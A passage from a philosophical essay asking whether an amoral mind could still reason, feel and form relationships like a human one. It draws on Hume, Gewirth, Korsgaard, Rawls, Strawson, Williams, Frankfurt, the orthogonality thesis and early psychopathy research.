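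The interpreter has a better reason to hesitate. Davidson retells Bruce Chatwin's story that Darwin took the native people of Patagonia for brutes and their language for grunts. In the 1880s the missionary Thomas Bridges found that the language had a complicated grammar and a vocabulary that no one had suspected. Other outsiders had noticed few words for moral ideas in languages they called primitive, and had assumed that the speakers had no such ideas. So the interpreter should look hard for signs of moral concern before she decides that Oskar has none. Perhaps he would never cheat a partner, or perhaps he thinks the stranger did something to deserve a beating. But she may find no such signs, and that will not make her doubt that he feels the cold.

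Davidson says that creatures "anything like us" have concepts such as right, loyal and kind, and use them in their judgements. He presents this as obvious, and it may be true of human beings, but the method of interpretation doesn't require it of Oskar. If Oskar were also indifferent to pain, warmth, food and company, the interpreter could not explain why he goes to the inn or avoids the ice, and she might doubt that he wants anything. But she can still explain these actions if he is indifferent only to right and wrong.

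## Does being rational commit a mind to morality?

An amoral person can want things, see good in them and make sense to an interpreter, but he might still be reasoning badly. Many philosophers have believed that anyone who thought clearly enough about what to do would have to give weight to right and wrong. If they are right, the finder who keeps the wallet without a qualm is irrational. He could still exist, since plenty of people reason badly, unless acting for reasons requires moral commitment, in which case a creature without it would not really act at all.

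### Hume and the sensible knave

David Hume thought that the finder need not be making any mistake. He held that reason discovers what is true but never moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he can pay for. If he didn't care about paying for anything, knowing the total would not get him to go to market. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume added that desires such as anger and thirst don't represent anything, so they can't be false in the way a belief can when it represents the world wrongly.

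He therefore thought a desire could be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious, or it may lead him to choose means that won't work. If the finder is right that the wallet contains cash and that the cash will cover his rent, his desire to keep it is not unreasonable in either way. Hume said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He said the same about choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, so he was not recommending selfishness.

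Most people feel that reason sometimes holds their desires back. Hume explains this by arguing that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On his view, if someone finds a wallet, is excited by the cash, then cools down and returns it, a calm desire has overcome the desire for the cash.

Hume's view implies that even very odd ultimate preferences are not irrational. In 1984 Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. The man seems irrational, and if he is, Hume was wrong to exempt all ultimate preferences from rational criticism. But this would not show that the finder is irrational too. The day of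 the week makes no difference to a pain, whereas the finder's preference reflects a real difference, because the loss of the wallet falls on someone else.

Hume describes his own amoral character, the "sensible knave", in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave knows that society depends on honesty and thinks honesty is usually the best policy, so he generally keeps the rules. But he acts dishonestly when it would profit him and do little harm to the social order. He would return the wallet if there were a witness, but keep it if he found it on an empty path.

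Hume admits it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer the knave would accept, but he offers several. He says that honest people have peace of mind, and that knaves get tempted, slip up and lose everyone's trust. Even a knave who is never caught, he adds, has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". These answers will mostly fail to impress a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy. He has no bad conscience to disturb him, and he doesn't value the character Hume says he has lost. He does have to worry about getting caught, but that is a reason for the care he already takes.

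### Villainy without inconsistency

Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever they want, and that reason itself requires us to obey them. A hypothetical imperative, such as "take the early train if you want to be in London by noon", gives no reason to someone who doesn't want to be in London.

Philippa Foot separated these two ideas in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). Rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply to people whatever they want. If a club forbids guests in the smoking room, a member who brings one in has broken the rule, even if he is about to resign and doesn't care. But few people would say that the rule therefore gives him a reason to obey it. Moral rules apply to the indifferent finder too, but Foot thought that a further argument was needed to show that he has a reason to follow them, and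 she did not believe that anyone had found one. She therefore held that he could be called a villain but not inconsistent.

Foot later changed her mind. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that, given the kind of creature humans are, acting well is part of reasoning well about what to do. A wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt has something wrong with it, and so does a person who sees no reason to keep a promise. The finder would be defective in this sense but still human, just as the wolf is still a wolf. Foot's later view therefore allows for an amoral human mind, but not for one that is reasoning well.

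### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Alan Gewirth tried to show that the amoral agent is inconsistent. His argument, which he developed in *Reason and Morality* (1978), assumes little more about the agent than that he acts voluntarily, has purposes and can follow logic. In the agent's own voice, it runs roughly like this:

1. I am acting for a purpose, which I regard as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
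3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought not to take them away from me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

"Good" in step 1 only means worth achieving. The burglar in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* regards stealing as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour, and well-being includes life, health and not being the victim of theft or broken promises. Up to step 5, the agent's claims are prudential, meaning based on his own needs. They become moral at step 6, where he must also consider everyone else's needs. Gewirth concluded that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own, which he called the Principle of Generic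 Consistency. The burglar violates this principle whenever he breaks into a house, and so contradicts himself.

A consistent amoral agent would reject step 4. He needs his freedom and will fight to keep it, but he doesn't have to think anyone ought to leave him alone. Similarly, a chess player knows she must protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to refrain from attacking it.

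Gewirth defends step 4 by arguing that denying it leads to a contradiction. If I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I must accept that they may take it away. It is then permissible for me not to have it, which contradicts my earlier claim that I must have it. Martin Golding objected that the amoral agent neither asserts nor denies that others ought to leave him alone, because he doesn't use words like "ought" and "right". He is therefore not committed to saying that others may take his freedom away, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

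Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, called this objection acute and said he had raised it against himself. He said it would be conclusive if a prudent amoralist could do without all such words. But in Gewirth's example, the amoralist's house is on fire and he can save his life only by climbing out of the window. If he is even minimally rational, he will accept that he ought to climb out. He must then accept that he ought to be free to do so, and therefore that nobody ought to stop him. His reason is that his life depends on it, so he must also hold that other people owe it to him not to interfere with his life, which amounts to claiming a right.

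The argument runs into trouble when it moves from what he should do to what other people should do. He ought to climb out because that is how he can stay alive, but other people may have no interest in whether he stays alive, so it does not follow that they ought not to stop him. Similarly, if a chess player ought to move her rook to an open file, it does not follow that her opponent ought to keep the file open for her.

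Gewirth answers that the agent makes demands on others from his own point of view, without assuming that they will accept them. Slaves can claim freedom from masters who will never agree. An amoral man can make demands too. He will shout "Let go!" if somebody seizes his arm, but that doesn't commit him to letting go of anybody else. If the "ought" in step 4 only expresses a demand, he can accept it, but it won't lead to rights for everyone at step 6. If it means that other people have a duty to leave him alone, it would lead to those rights, but Gewirth has given him no reason to accept it.

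Other critics accept the argument up to step 5 but reject step 6. Adina Schwartz argued that the agent can coherently refuse to grant others the rights he demands for himself, because he may not want them to achieve their goals. According to James Sterba, a prudential right guides only the person who has it. If I generalise my own prudential right, I must accept that each of us should look after himself, but I don't acquire a duty to look after you.

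Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, replies that these critics overlook what prudence involves. A prudent woman knows that her purposes will change. She may want to swim the English Channel this year and write a philosophical treatise in ten years, so she cares about what she will need for any purpose. According to Bauhn, she therefore comes to identify with the role of an agent in general, claims her rights as an agent, and must grant the same rights to all agents. But she can want what any agent would need without wanting every agent to have it. A woman who packs the bandages and aspirin that any traveller might need may be packing them only for herself. Bauhn's defence also requires the prudent woman to care about her whole future, but Hume thought that knowingly preferring a lesser good to a greater one is not contrary to reason.

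### Korsgaard's argument from my ends to your humanity

Christine Korsgaard starts from the human capacity for reflection. In the lectures that became *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she contrasts people with other animals, whose desires lead them straight to action. A person can notice a desire, step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to do anything. Korsgaard's argument, which draws heavily on Kant, has roughly these steps:

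1. I can step back from any desire, so I act on it only if I endorse it as a reason.
2. To endorse it, I need some principle that distinguishes reasons from mere impulses.
3. I find such principles in the ways I value myself, for example as a mother, a friend or a carpenter.
4. I need to value myself in some such way only because I am a reflective being who cannot act without reasons. This is what Korsgaard means by my humanity.
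5. So if I treat any of my ends as worth pursuing, I must value my own humanity.
6. Reasons cannot be private, so I must value other people's humanity too.

Korsgaard says that moral obligation is "not yet on the table" at step 3. A woman at this step might see her role in life as looking after her own interests, which would make her an egoist. Or she might see herself as ruled by her passions and treat whatever she wants at the moment as a reason. Either way she has a principle, so she meets the demands of reflection so far.

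An amoral agent who agreed with Hume could reject step 5. He wants to pay his rent, and on reflection he still wants to, but he may not think that this makes him valuable. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, reports a similar objection from John Skorupski, who asks why there couldn't be valuable things to do even if human beings had no value themselves. Stern thinks Korsgaard would reply that it is no less mysterious for things to be valuable without anyone's valuing them. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, in a way that makes it worth pursuing, and that we thereby express the value we place on ourselves. The finder can deny that he does this, since he may think only that paying the rent is good for him.

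Someone might also accept that we have to value ourselves but wonder whether we are right to. Korsgaard answers that value is visible only from the point of view of a person making choices. We can't find it from the outside, just as we couldn't find the colours someone sees by opening his skull. Stern thinks one version of her argument for valuing one's own humanity succeeds if value is understood this way.

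Even if it does, an egoist can value his own humanity and reject step 6. To answer him, Korsgaard adapts Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against private languages. Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that only he could understand, because there would be no difference between using its words correctly and merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that reasons must likewise be something people can share. Skorupski replies that people can share the egoist's reasons in the relevant sense, since they can understand them and agree that they are good reasons for him. In chess, for example, I can see why my opponent should take my queen without having any reason to help her do it.

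Korsgaard also appeals to what happens when people talk to each other. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, she thinks you can't go on just as before, because you can't hear his words as mere noise, and once you understand them you have to acknowledge that he has given you a reason to stop. This describes most people fairly well, but an amoral tormentor could understand every word, agree that he would hate being treated that way, and carry on. To show that he has overlooked a reason, Korsgaard would need to establish that understanding someone's plea involves accepting it as a reason, which he denies.

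### Agents and shmagents

Gewirth and Korsgaard can both be read as constitutivists, who hold that the norms binding an agent follow from what it is to be an agent. Deryck Beyleveld, who defends Gewirth, holds that agents who think they may violate the Principle of Generic Consistency contradict the fact that they are agents. For Korsgaard, a person acts only by making herself into a unified agent who lives by a principle.

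This approach is appealing because it might give a person a reason to be moral that doesn't depend on what he happens to want. If a chess player asks why she should try to checkmate her opponent, we can say that this is the aim of the game she is playing. If action also has an aim, perhaps we can answer a person who asks why he should be moral in the same way.

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch objected that this answer raises another question. The chess player can ask why she should play chess and not some other game with the same pieces. Similarly, even if being an agent requires aiming to be unified in Korsgaard's way, the finder can say that he is happy to be a "shmagent", something just like an agent but without this aim. He still moves about, gets what he wants and pays his rent. If he has no reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, the norms of agency seem to have no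 authority over him.

Constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way one can opt out of chess, an argument Luca Ferrero developed in 2009. Someone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is something agents do, so he can't step outside agency to ask the question. He could take a sleeping pill to stop being an agent for a few hours, but taking it would itself be an action.

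Enoch answered in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to care about winning it. For example, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may know the aim of the game and still see no reason to pursue it, and he can wonder whether he has one even in the middle of a game. Enoch also thinks it does not help the constitutivist to show that a sceptic who asks the question is already an agent, because this may embarrass the sceptic but leaves the question unanswered for everyone else.

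Defenders can point out that the prisoner judges chess by other interests, such as his wish to go home, whereas nobody has interests outside agency. This difference is real, but whether it matters to the finder depends on what the aim of agency includes. If it includes only weighing reasons and choosing means to one's ends, he probably can't escape it, but he has no need to, because he does these things all the time. If it includes valuing other people's humanity, he appears to have escaped it already. A philosopher may then call him a shmagent, but the name would not change his thoughts, his plans or the people around him.

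### All possible minds and human-like minds

Writers on artificial intelligence have a similar dispute about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to be good. Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He doesn't need to show that Kant was wrong about reason, because a machine that lacked reason in Kant's sense could still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

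In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls once believing that a superintelligence with no built-in moral ideas was bound to discover what was right. He came to think that it would have no way to begin, because it would not know which line of thought was about morality or what would count as an answer.

His *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) makes the more general claim that for any argument, there is a possible mind it would not persuade. A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is an event inside it. Suppose a transistor in some artificial mind puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts a conclusion. We could build an almost identical mind containing a little grey man who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. An argument could persuade every possible mind only if something stopped the grey man even though nobody had built the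 mind to stop him.

This seems right, though if Davidson's view of interpretation is even roughly correct, a system with enough grey men in it would have no beliefs at all. But it is not an objection to Gewirth. We could also build a mind that rejects the proof that no fraction is equal to √2, and that mind would be wrong. Gewirth claimed that the amoral agent contradicts himself, which could be true even if the agent never accepted it. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?* (2008) takes a similar view of "Space Cannibals" who enjoy killing and whom no fact or argument could ever persuade that murder is wrong. He insists that they are mistaken, but when someone asks him where their mistake lies, he can only guess that they have "a bad axiom".

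Even if a brilliant mind could lack any concern for right and wrong, that would not show that a human-like mind could. Similarly, the fact that some bacteria live without oxygen does not mean that a horse can. The machine that counts sand need not have fears, attachments or neighbours. In a creature that has all of these, it may be impossible to remove moral concern without removing much else. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every human with an intact brain, but he sets this aside as a different philosophical matter. It is the more relevant possibility for the question of a human-like mind.

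Hume gives the two questions different answers. He thought that reason does not require anyone to care about other people, but that everybody does care, at least a little. He says we have "some particle of the dove" in us along with the wolf and the serpent. This benevolence may be too weak to make us act, but other things being equal, it still makes us prefer what helps mankind to what harms it. The finder might therefore carry the empty wallet past the owner's letterbox and still have a faint preference for the owner to get it back. Hume limits this claim to the human heart as it is at present, which leaves open whether a creature could reason as well as we do and have a different kind of heart.

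## Could someone without morality have human feelings and relationships?

Human emotions may depend on caring about right and wrong, even if reason does not require it. If nobody could love a friend, trust a colleague or resent an insult without some moral concern, an amoral mind might still exist, but it could not be much like a human one.

John Rawls claims that feelings such as guilt and resentment contain moral ideas, and that anyone capable of love, friendship and trust is liable to have these feelings. He argued for this in *The Sense of Justice* (1963), where he set out to show how Rousseau could be right that our sense of justice grows naturally out of our earliest affections, and he developed the argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971).

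### Guilt, fear and regret

Suppose a man has cheated his business partner and can't sleep. If he is awake because the police may come, he is afraid. If he is thinking about the contracts he will lose when his partner leaves, he regrets what he did. He feels guilty only if he would explain his state by saying that he broke his partner's trust or took more than his share. According to Rawls, these explanations distinguish the feelings, since a pounding heart and a tight stomach can go with any of them. A man who grew up in a strict sect may feel uneasy at the theatre long after he has stopped believing that plays are wicked. Rawls says this is not proper guilt, because the man doesn't intend to apologise to anyone or stop going.

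Resentment and indignation contain moral ideas too. We resent what we regard as wrongs to ourselves, and we are indignant about wrongs to others. Someone with no idea of wrong could feel neither, though he could be frightened, sorry or furious. If one egoist deceives another, the one deceived may be enraged, but Rawls thinks the victim has no grounds for complaint, because he doesn't accept any principle that the deceiver has broken.

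Rawls admits that anger and resentment can look the same for a while, but he thinks we can usually tell them apart over time. One way is to see what makes the feeling go away. If a woman cuts down a tree that her neighbour loved, he may resent it, but his resentment should fade when he learns that she had the right to cut it down because it was hers. If he was only angry, he may stay angry, because the tree is still gone.

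### Does love bring guilt with it?

A man who loves his sister is happy in her company, afraid for her when she is in danger, and heartbroken if she dies. If someone cheats her, he is indignant, and if he cheats her himself, he feels guilty. Rawls thinks loving her consists in being disposed to have all these feelings when the occasion arises. A brother who never felt indignant on her behalf would be as unusual as one who did not grieve for her. So if a man could wrong his sister without guilt, we would have reason to doubt that he loved her.

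Rawls supports this with an account of how children acquire a conscience. When parents plainly love a child, she comes to love and trust them in return, and not just for what she can get from them. She accepts their rules, even though many seem arbitrary to her, and when she breaks one she wants to confess and make up. Later she forms similar ties with teammates and colleagues. If she lets them down, she offers to put things right, accepts criticism, and finds it harder to be angry with others who let them down. Rawls thinks a manipulator who has none of these inclinations is only pretending to be friendly, even if he is just as good at seeing things from other people's point of view.

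Rawls concludes that someone who had no sense of justice, and acted fairly only when it served their interests, would have no ties of friendship, affection or trust. That person would lack "certain fundamental attitudes and capacities included under the notion of humanity". Rawls argues that anyone who loves is liable to guilt, so we could not get rid of that liability without losing a great deal else. He does not offer this as a reason to be just.

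But Rawls's conclusion is about an egoist, and as Marks pointed out, amoral people need not be egoists. A woman might sit up all night with her sick brother because she can't bear to see him in pain, and never ask whether she ought to. Rawls says that people with attachments recognise reasons for acting fairly other than self-interest. She has such reasons, but they come from her love for her brother, not from an idea of justice. Rawls traces both affection and the sense of justice to a tendency to respond in kind, and he thinks creatures who responded to love with hate would soon have died out. An amoral person can have this tendency too, growing fond of people who are kind to her.

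Rawls also says that attachments make people liable to moral feelings only after the necessary moral development. A two-year-old loves her father before she could have much idea of wronging him. Somebody who never acquired moral concepts might go on loving people in that way, but with an adult's knowledge of what they need. Rawls's argument is therefore stronger against the amoralist, who knows that it is wrong to cheat his sister. If he cheats her and feels nothing, it is hard to believe that he loves her. But he might feel dreadful about making her unhappy without caring that he did wrong.

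His feeling would be close to what Bernard Williams called agent-regret in 1976. It would differ from guilt, and also from regret as Rawls describes it, which is about one's own interests. In Williams's example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels worse than a passer-by who saw the accident. He is troubled because he did it, although he need not think he did anything wrong. A loving person without morality could presumably feel this and try to make amends because of it.

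Love without morality would still differ from ordinary love when a wrong does no harm. Suppose a woman reads her sister's diary and puts it back, and the sister never finds out. Most loving sisters would feel at least a little guilty. If the woman had no moral concern, she would have nothing to feel sorry about, because she hasn't hurt anyone she loves.

Trust would be different too. Annette Baier pointed out in 1986 that we can rely on people without trusting them. Kant's neighbours supposedly used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. A person without moral concepts could rely on her friends and feel safe with them. If they failed her, she would be disappointed and perhaps hurt, but she would not think they had betrayed her. Her friends could count on her only while she stayed fond of them or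 it suited her.

### Strawson on resentment and gratitude

If someone steps on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. The example comes from Peter Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which is about how much we care whether other people show us goodwill, ill will or indifference. Philosophers call resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the attitudes others show towards us.

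If a man treads on your hand, two kinds of explanation might stop you resenting him. The first, such as "he was pushed", suggests that he meant no disrespect, so you stop resenting the injury but still expect goodwill from him. The second, such as "he's only a child" or "he's deranged", suggests that he isn't someone to expect goodwill from. You then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. You may fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways. But Strawson says that if your attitude is wholly objective, you can fight him but not quarrel with him, and negotiate with him but not reason with him.

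Strawson argued that no general theory, such as the theory that earlier causes determine everything people do, could lead us to take this attitude to everyone all the time. The Open University's *New light on compatibilist versus incompatibilist debate* takes him to mean that reactive attitudes are a necessary part of anything we would recognise as a person's life. If so, a mind without them would hardly be human-like.

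It is less clear that an amoral mind would lack them. Strawson distinguishes resentment at how others treat us, indignation at how they treat third parties, and guilt about how we treat others. He thinks these attitudes have common roots in human nature. He says that if we can imagine someone in whom one or two of these attitudes are fully developed and the rest are completely absent, we are imagining "a moral idiot or a saint". An amoral person who resented being mistreated, but never felt guilt or indignation, would presumably be a moral idiot in this sense.

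Rawls would say that someone without morality cannot even feel resentment, because resentment contains the idea of a wrong. Strawson seems to require less. He applies the word "moral" mainly to attitudes we can have on behalf of others, so resenting an injury to oneself need not be moral. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he is also rather unclear about what we demand of one another. He usually says goodwill, but sometimes regard, affection or esteem. If affection is enough, a man can be hurt that his oldest friend forgot his birthday without thinking the friend had a duty to remember it. Oliver Wendell Holmes remarked in 1881 that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. So a creature can mind ill will without an idea of right and wrong, whether or not we call its reaction resentment.

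A relationship also depends on how other people see the amoral person. Strawson says that when we think someone lacks a moral sense altogether, we tend to suspend our ordinary attitudes to him. If Oskar's neighbours in the village worked out that he was amoral, they might stop reproaching him for cheating at cards and only try to prevent it. He would then be rather alone, even if he was fond of them. But Strawson allows that we can suspend these attitudes only partly. Parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to argue with. Oskar's friends could treat him the same way, especially as he understands their complaints and may be sorry to see them upset.

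How strongly all this counts against an amoral mind depends on what kind of claim Strawson is making. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi's book about the essay, many readers think he is claiming that people are psychologically incapable of giving up the reactive attitudes. Others think he is making the conceptual point that nobody can question a whole practice using ideas the practice supplies. Hieronymi thinks neither reading prepares us for the central passages. On the psychological reading, a mind built differently from ours might still do without these attitudes. Strawson says only that losing them is practically inconceivable "for us as we are". He is also talking about everyone losing them at once, and a society might survive one member without guilt or indignation more easily than a whole population without them.

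### A gangster who loves his mother

Williams's *The amoralist* (2013), a chapter he first published in 1972, is about a man who isn't moved by moral considerations, whether or not he makes moral judgements. If this man cares about nobody, Williams thinks he is a psychopath, and it would be silly to try to argue him into morality. But he may care about some people, like the gangster in a film who is ruthless at work and devoted to his mother. He is still amoral, because he has no interest in fairness and helps people only when he feels like it.

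When his mother is ill, though, the gangster looks after her because she is ill. Williams thinks morality depends on this kind of thought, since the gangster is responding to another person's need. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Williams's argument is that the gangster is not very different psychologically from a moral person. He needs a wider imagination and wider sympathies more than he needs an argument. If we could get him to imagine a stranger's situation, he might begin to care about that person too. He might then come to care about people whom others have treated badly, and so acquire a rough idea of fairness.

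The gangster could answer that he looks after his mother because she is his mother. The course notes describe caring about her needs and nobody else's as a kind of inconsistency, but it is hard to see the contradiction. A football fan who wants only his own team to win may be narrow, and so may the gangster, but neither has made a mistake in logic.

Pantazatos objects that even if we extended the gangster's sympathies, they would motivate him only to an arbitrary degree. He would be kinder, but his kindness would still depend on whom he happened to like. He might feel sorry for a neighbour with a sad face but not for an equally unfortunate neighbour who bores him.

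Williams could accept much of this, because he claims only that the gangster might come to care about more people. The gangster's love for his mother may make it easier for him to become moral without making him moral already, just as someone who speaks Portuguese can learn Spanish fairly easily but still has to learn it. The example is more useful to people who think an amoral human-like mind is possible than to people who don't, because Williams describes a man with no general concern for right and wrong whose affection for his mother seems entirely real.

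### Wantons and people with projects

People have preferences about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and want not to take it. One hates his addiction and always struggles against it, but always loses. He wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The other addict does whatever he most wants and doesn't care which desire is stronger.

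Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. He thinks all animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be intelligent and deliberate. For example, a wanton who is addicted to a drug may think carefully about where to buy it and how to pay for it, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him.

For Frankfurt, having a second-order volition means caring about which desire moves one to act, beyond just wanting one's desires to be different. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to have the craving but doesn't want it to make him take the drug, and he might lock the drug away in case he does come to crave it.

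A wanton cannot be guided by morality, but many amoral people would not be wantons. Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not have a moral basis, or any particular basis. A violinist might be willing to ruin a rival without hesitation to get into a better orchestra. She wants to act on her desire to practise rather than her desire to drink, and she is disgusted with herself when she doesn't. She has no more moral concern than a wanton, but she has a project and wants it to prevail over her other desires.

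Frankfurt concludes that wantons are not persons. *Frankfurt II*, another set of the MIT notes, objects that this looks like stipulation, since most of us would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person. Whatever we call him, he would have trouble with plans. He might build a house over several years, as long as he wanted to work on it each day. Suppose he knows on Friday that by Saturday he will want whisky more than he wants to work, and that drinking will set the work back a week. A man who cares about the house will pour the whisky away, because he doesn't want to act on Saturday's desire to drink. If the wanton pours it away for the same reason, he is no longer a wanton, because he now wants one of his desires rather than another to determine what he does.

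### Removing one thing at a time

We can find where an amoral mind stops being human-like by imagining an ordinary adult and taking away features of their mind. This tests only whether the mind that remains is coherent, not whether a child could develop one like it, since children may need one feeling in order to acquire another, as they do in Rawls's account.

Ruth is forty, runs a bakery, and has a daughter and a few close friends. She is about as honest as most people. We first remove her capacity for guilt. When she realises she has been overcharging a café, her apology may sound rather flat, but she still judges that overcharging was wrong and refunds the money for that reason. She can be afraid of losing the customer, ashamed of her carelessness, and indignant when other bakers cheat. Strawson might be surprised that she reproaches others but not herself. She is clearly human-like,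 though, and she isn't amoral.

If Ruth also lost her concern for strangers, she would feel little or nothing when she read about a flood abroad, and she would no longer give to charity out of pity. Much of her indignation might go too, since it was often on behalf of people she had never met. She could still love her daughter, resent a rude customer, and keep her word to strangers because she thought she ought to. Kant described a man with little sympathy for others who helps them purely from duty, and thought his conduct had a special moral worth. Ruth would be colder than most people, but she would still be human-like and would not be amoral.

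Removing her moral concepts makes her amoral. She now sees overcharging the café only as something that would annoy its owner and might get her into trouble. She loses indignation, resentment as Rawls understands it, and the kind of forgiveness that consists in giving up resentment. If a supplier swindles her, she is furious and finds another supplier. When her friends argue about who behaved badly at a wedding, she follows the argument much as an atheist follows a dispute about what is holy. But she still lies awake when her daughter is late home, misses her father, and feels warmly towards people who have been kind to her. When she tells her friends she will meet them at six, she usually turns up, because she likes them and knows they will be waiting. If we had left her the concepts and taken away only their influence on her, she would be an amoralist, but she could have much the same feelings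 and would still be human-like, as she is without the concepts.

Next, she stops caring whether anyone approves of her. She no longer feels embarrassed or enjoys praise, though she can still be dissatisfied with a bad loaf by her own standards. She looks after her reputation only because she needs customers. The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a drive for approval lies behind much of ordinary human decency, and until now, wanting to be well thought of might have kept her behaviour close to her neighbours'. Now only affection, habit and prudence keep it there. Her friendships suffer, because people who love someone usually want that person to think well of them. Perhaps she can enjoy her daughter's company and want her to be happy without wanting her good opinion. Ruth is now a very odd woman, but she has fears, pleasures and people she loves, so I would still call her human-like.

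If we take away Ruth's attachments to other people, she loses love, grief and loneliness, along with the hurt that only someone close can cause. She can still enjoy her dinner, worry about her health, lose her temper in traffic and want the bakery to do well. But she regards everyone, including her daughter, as someone to manage. She is now the person Rawls had in mind, who is fair only when it benefits her and only pretends to be friendly. A human-like mind has to be capable of attachment, so Ruth no longer has one. Losing her moral concepts did not cause this, because she still loved her daughter after she lost them. Whether real people who lack guilt also lack attachment is a question for clinical research.

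Finally, she could lose any preference about which of her desires moves her. She gets up at four to bake if she wants money more than sleep, stays in bed if she doesn't, and doesn't mind which. She still feels fear and pleasure and can work out where to buy cheap flour. But the bakery will last only as long as she happens to want to go in each morning, and she will do nothing today to guard against being lazy tomorrow. She has lost much of the human ability to plan, as well as the ability to love. She wouldn't need morality to plan again, since the violinist has none and still practises every day.

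## Are psychopaths amoral?

Ruth lost her guilt and her moral concepts in a thought experiment, but psychiatrists have described real people who seem to lack at least guilt. Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) made psychopathy widely known, listed a lack of remorse and an incapacity for love among its signs. If he was right, clinicians may already have met an amoral mind, which would show that one is possible.

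Both sides of the dispute over internalism have therefore cited psychopaths as evidence. Externalists say that psychopaths judge acts to be wrong but don't care. Internalists such as Smith and Prinz say that psychopaths only appear to make moral judgements. Both sides assume that something is missing from psychopaths' morality, but researchers have struggled to confirm this.

### From "moral insanity" to a score out of 40

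In 1786 the American physician Benjamin Rush wrote about a man called Servin, who was brilliant at science and art but had no grasp of laws or morals. Sackris writes in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Rush thought people could lose the ability to tell right from wrong and keep their other abilities. Writers on psychopathy also often cite James Prichard, an English doctor who described "moral insanity" in the 1830s. But Prichard used "moral" to mean roughly "emotional" as opposed to "intellectual", as in "moral support". His patients had disordered feelings or habits without delusions, and many of them were gloomy or overexcited rather than wicked.

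Cleckley compared one patient to a colour-blind man, because the patient could talk about goodness and evil but was not moved by them. The patient was equally indifferent to beauty, humour and serious literature, so his impairment was much broader than a lack of morality.

In 1991, the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published a checklist that drew on Cleckley's descriptions. A clinician interviews someone, reads their files, and gives them 0, 1 or 2 points on each of twenty items, such as glibness, pathological lying and juvenile delinquency. Clinicians and researchers usually count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy, though some use 25, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* The threshold is a convention, and someone who scores 29 may differ very little from someone who scores 30.

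Only four of the items directly concern conscience and feeling: lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, and failure to accept responsibility. Together they add at most 8 points, so someone could score zero on all four and still reach 30 with full marks on fifteen other items. Real scores are rarely so lopsided, but a high total does not by itself show that a person has no conscience, because much of it may come from a long criminal record and a reckless life.

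Many studies don't use the checklist. They ask students or members of the public to describe themselves in a questionnaire, so a "highly psychopathic" participant may just be a student who is more callous than her classmates.

### Hitting people and talking in class

Children as young as three think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but wrong to hit another child whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral. The article *Psychopaths and blame* describes how researchers came to use this distinction to test whether psychopaths understand morality.

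In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopathic men and ten other men, all in secure British hospitals, distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. He expected the psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only because someone had forbidden it. Instead, they said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair concluded that the psychopaths could not tell the two kinds of rule apart. He suggested that they called everything very wrong to show that they had learned the rules.

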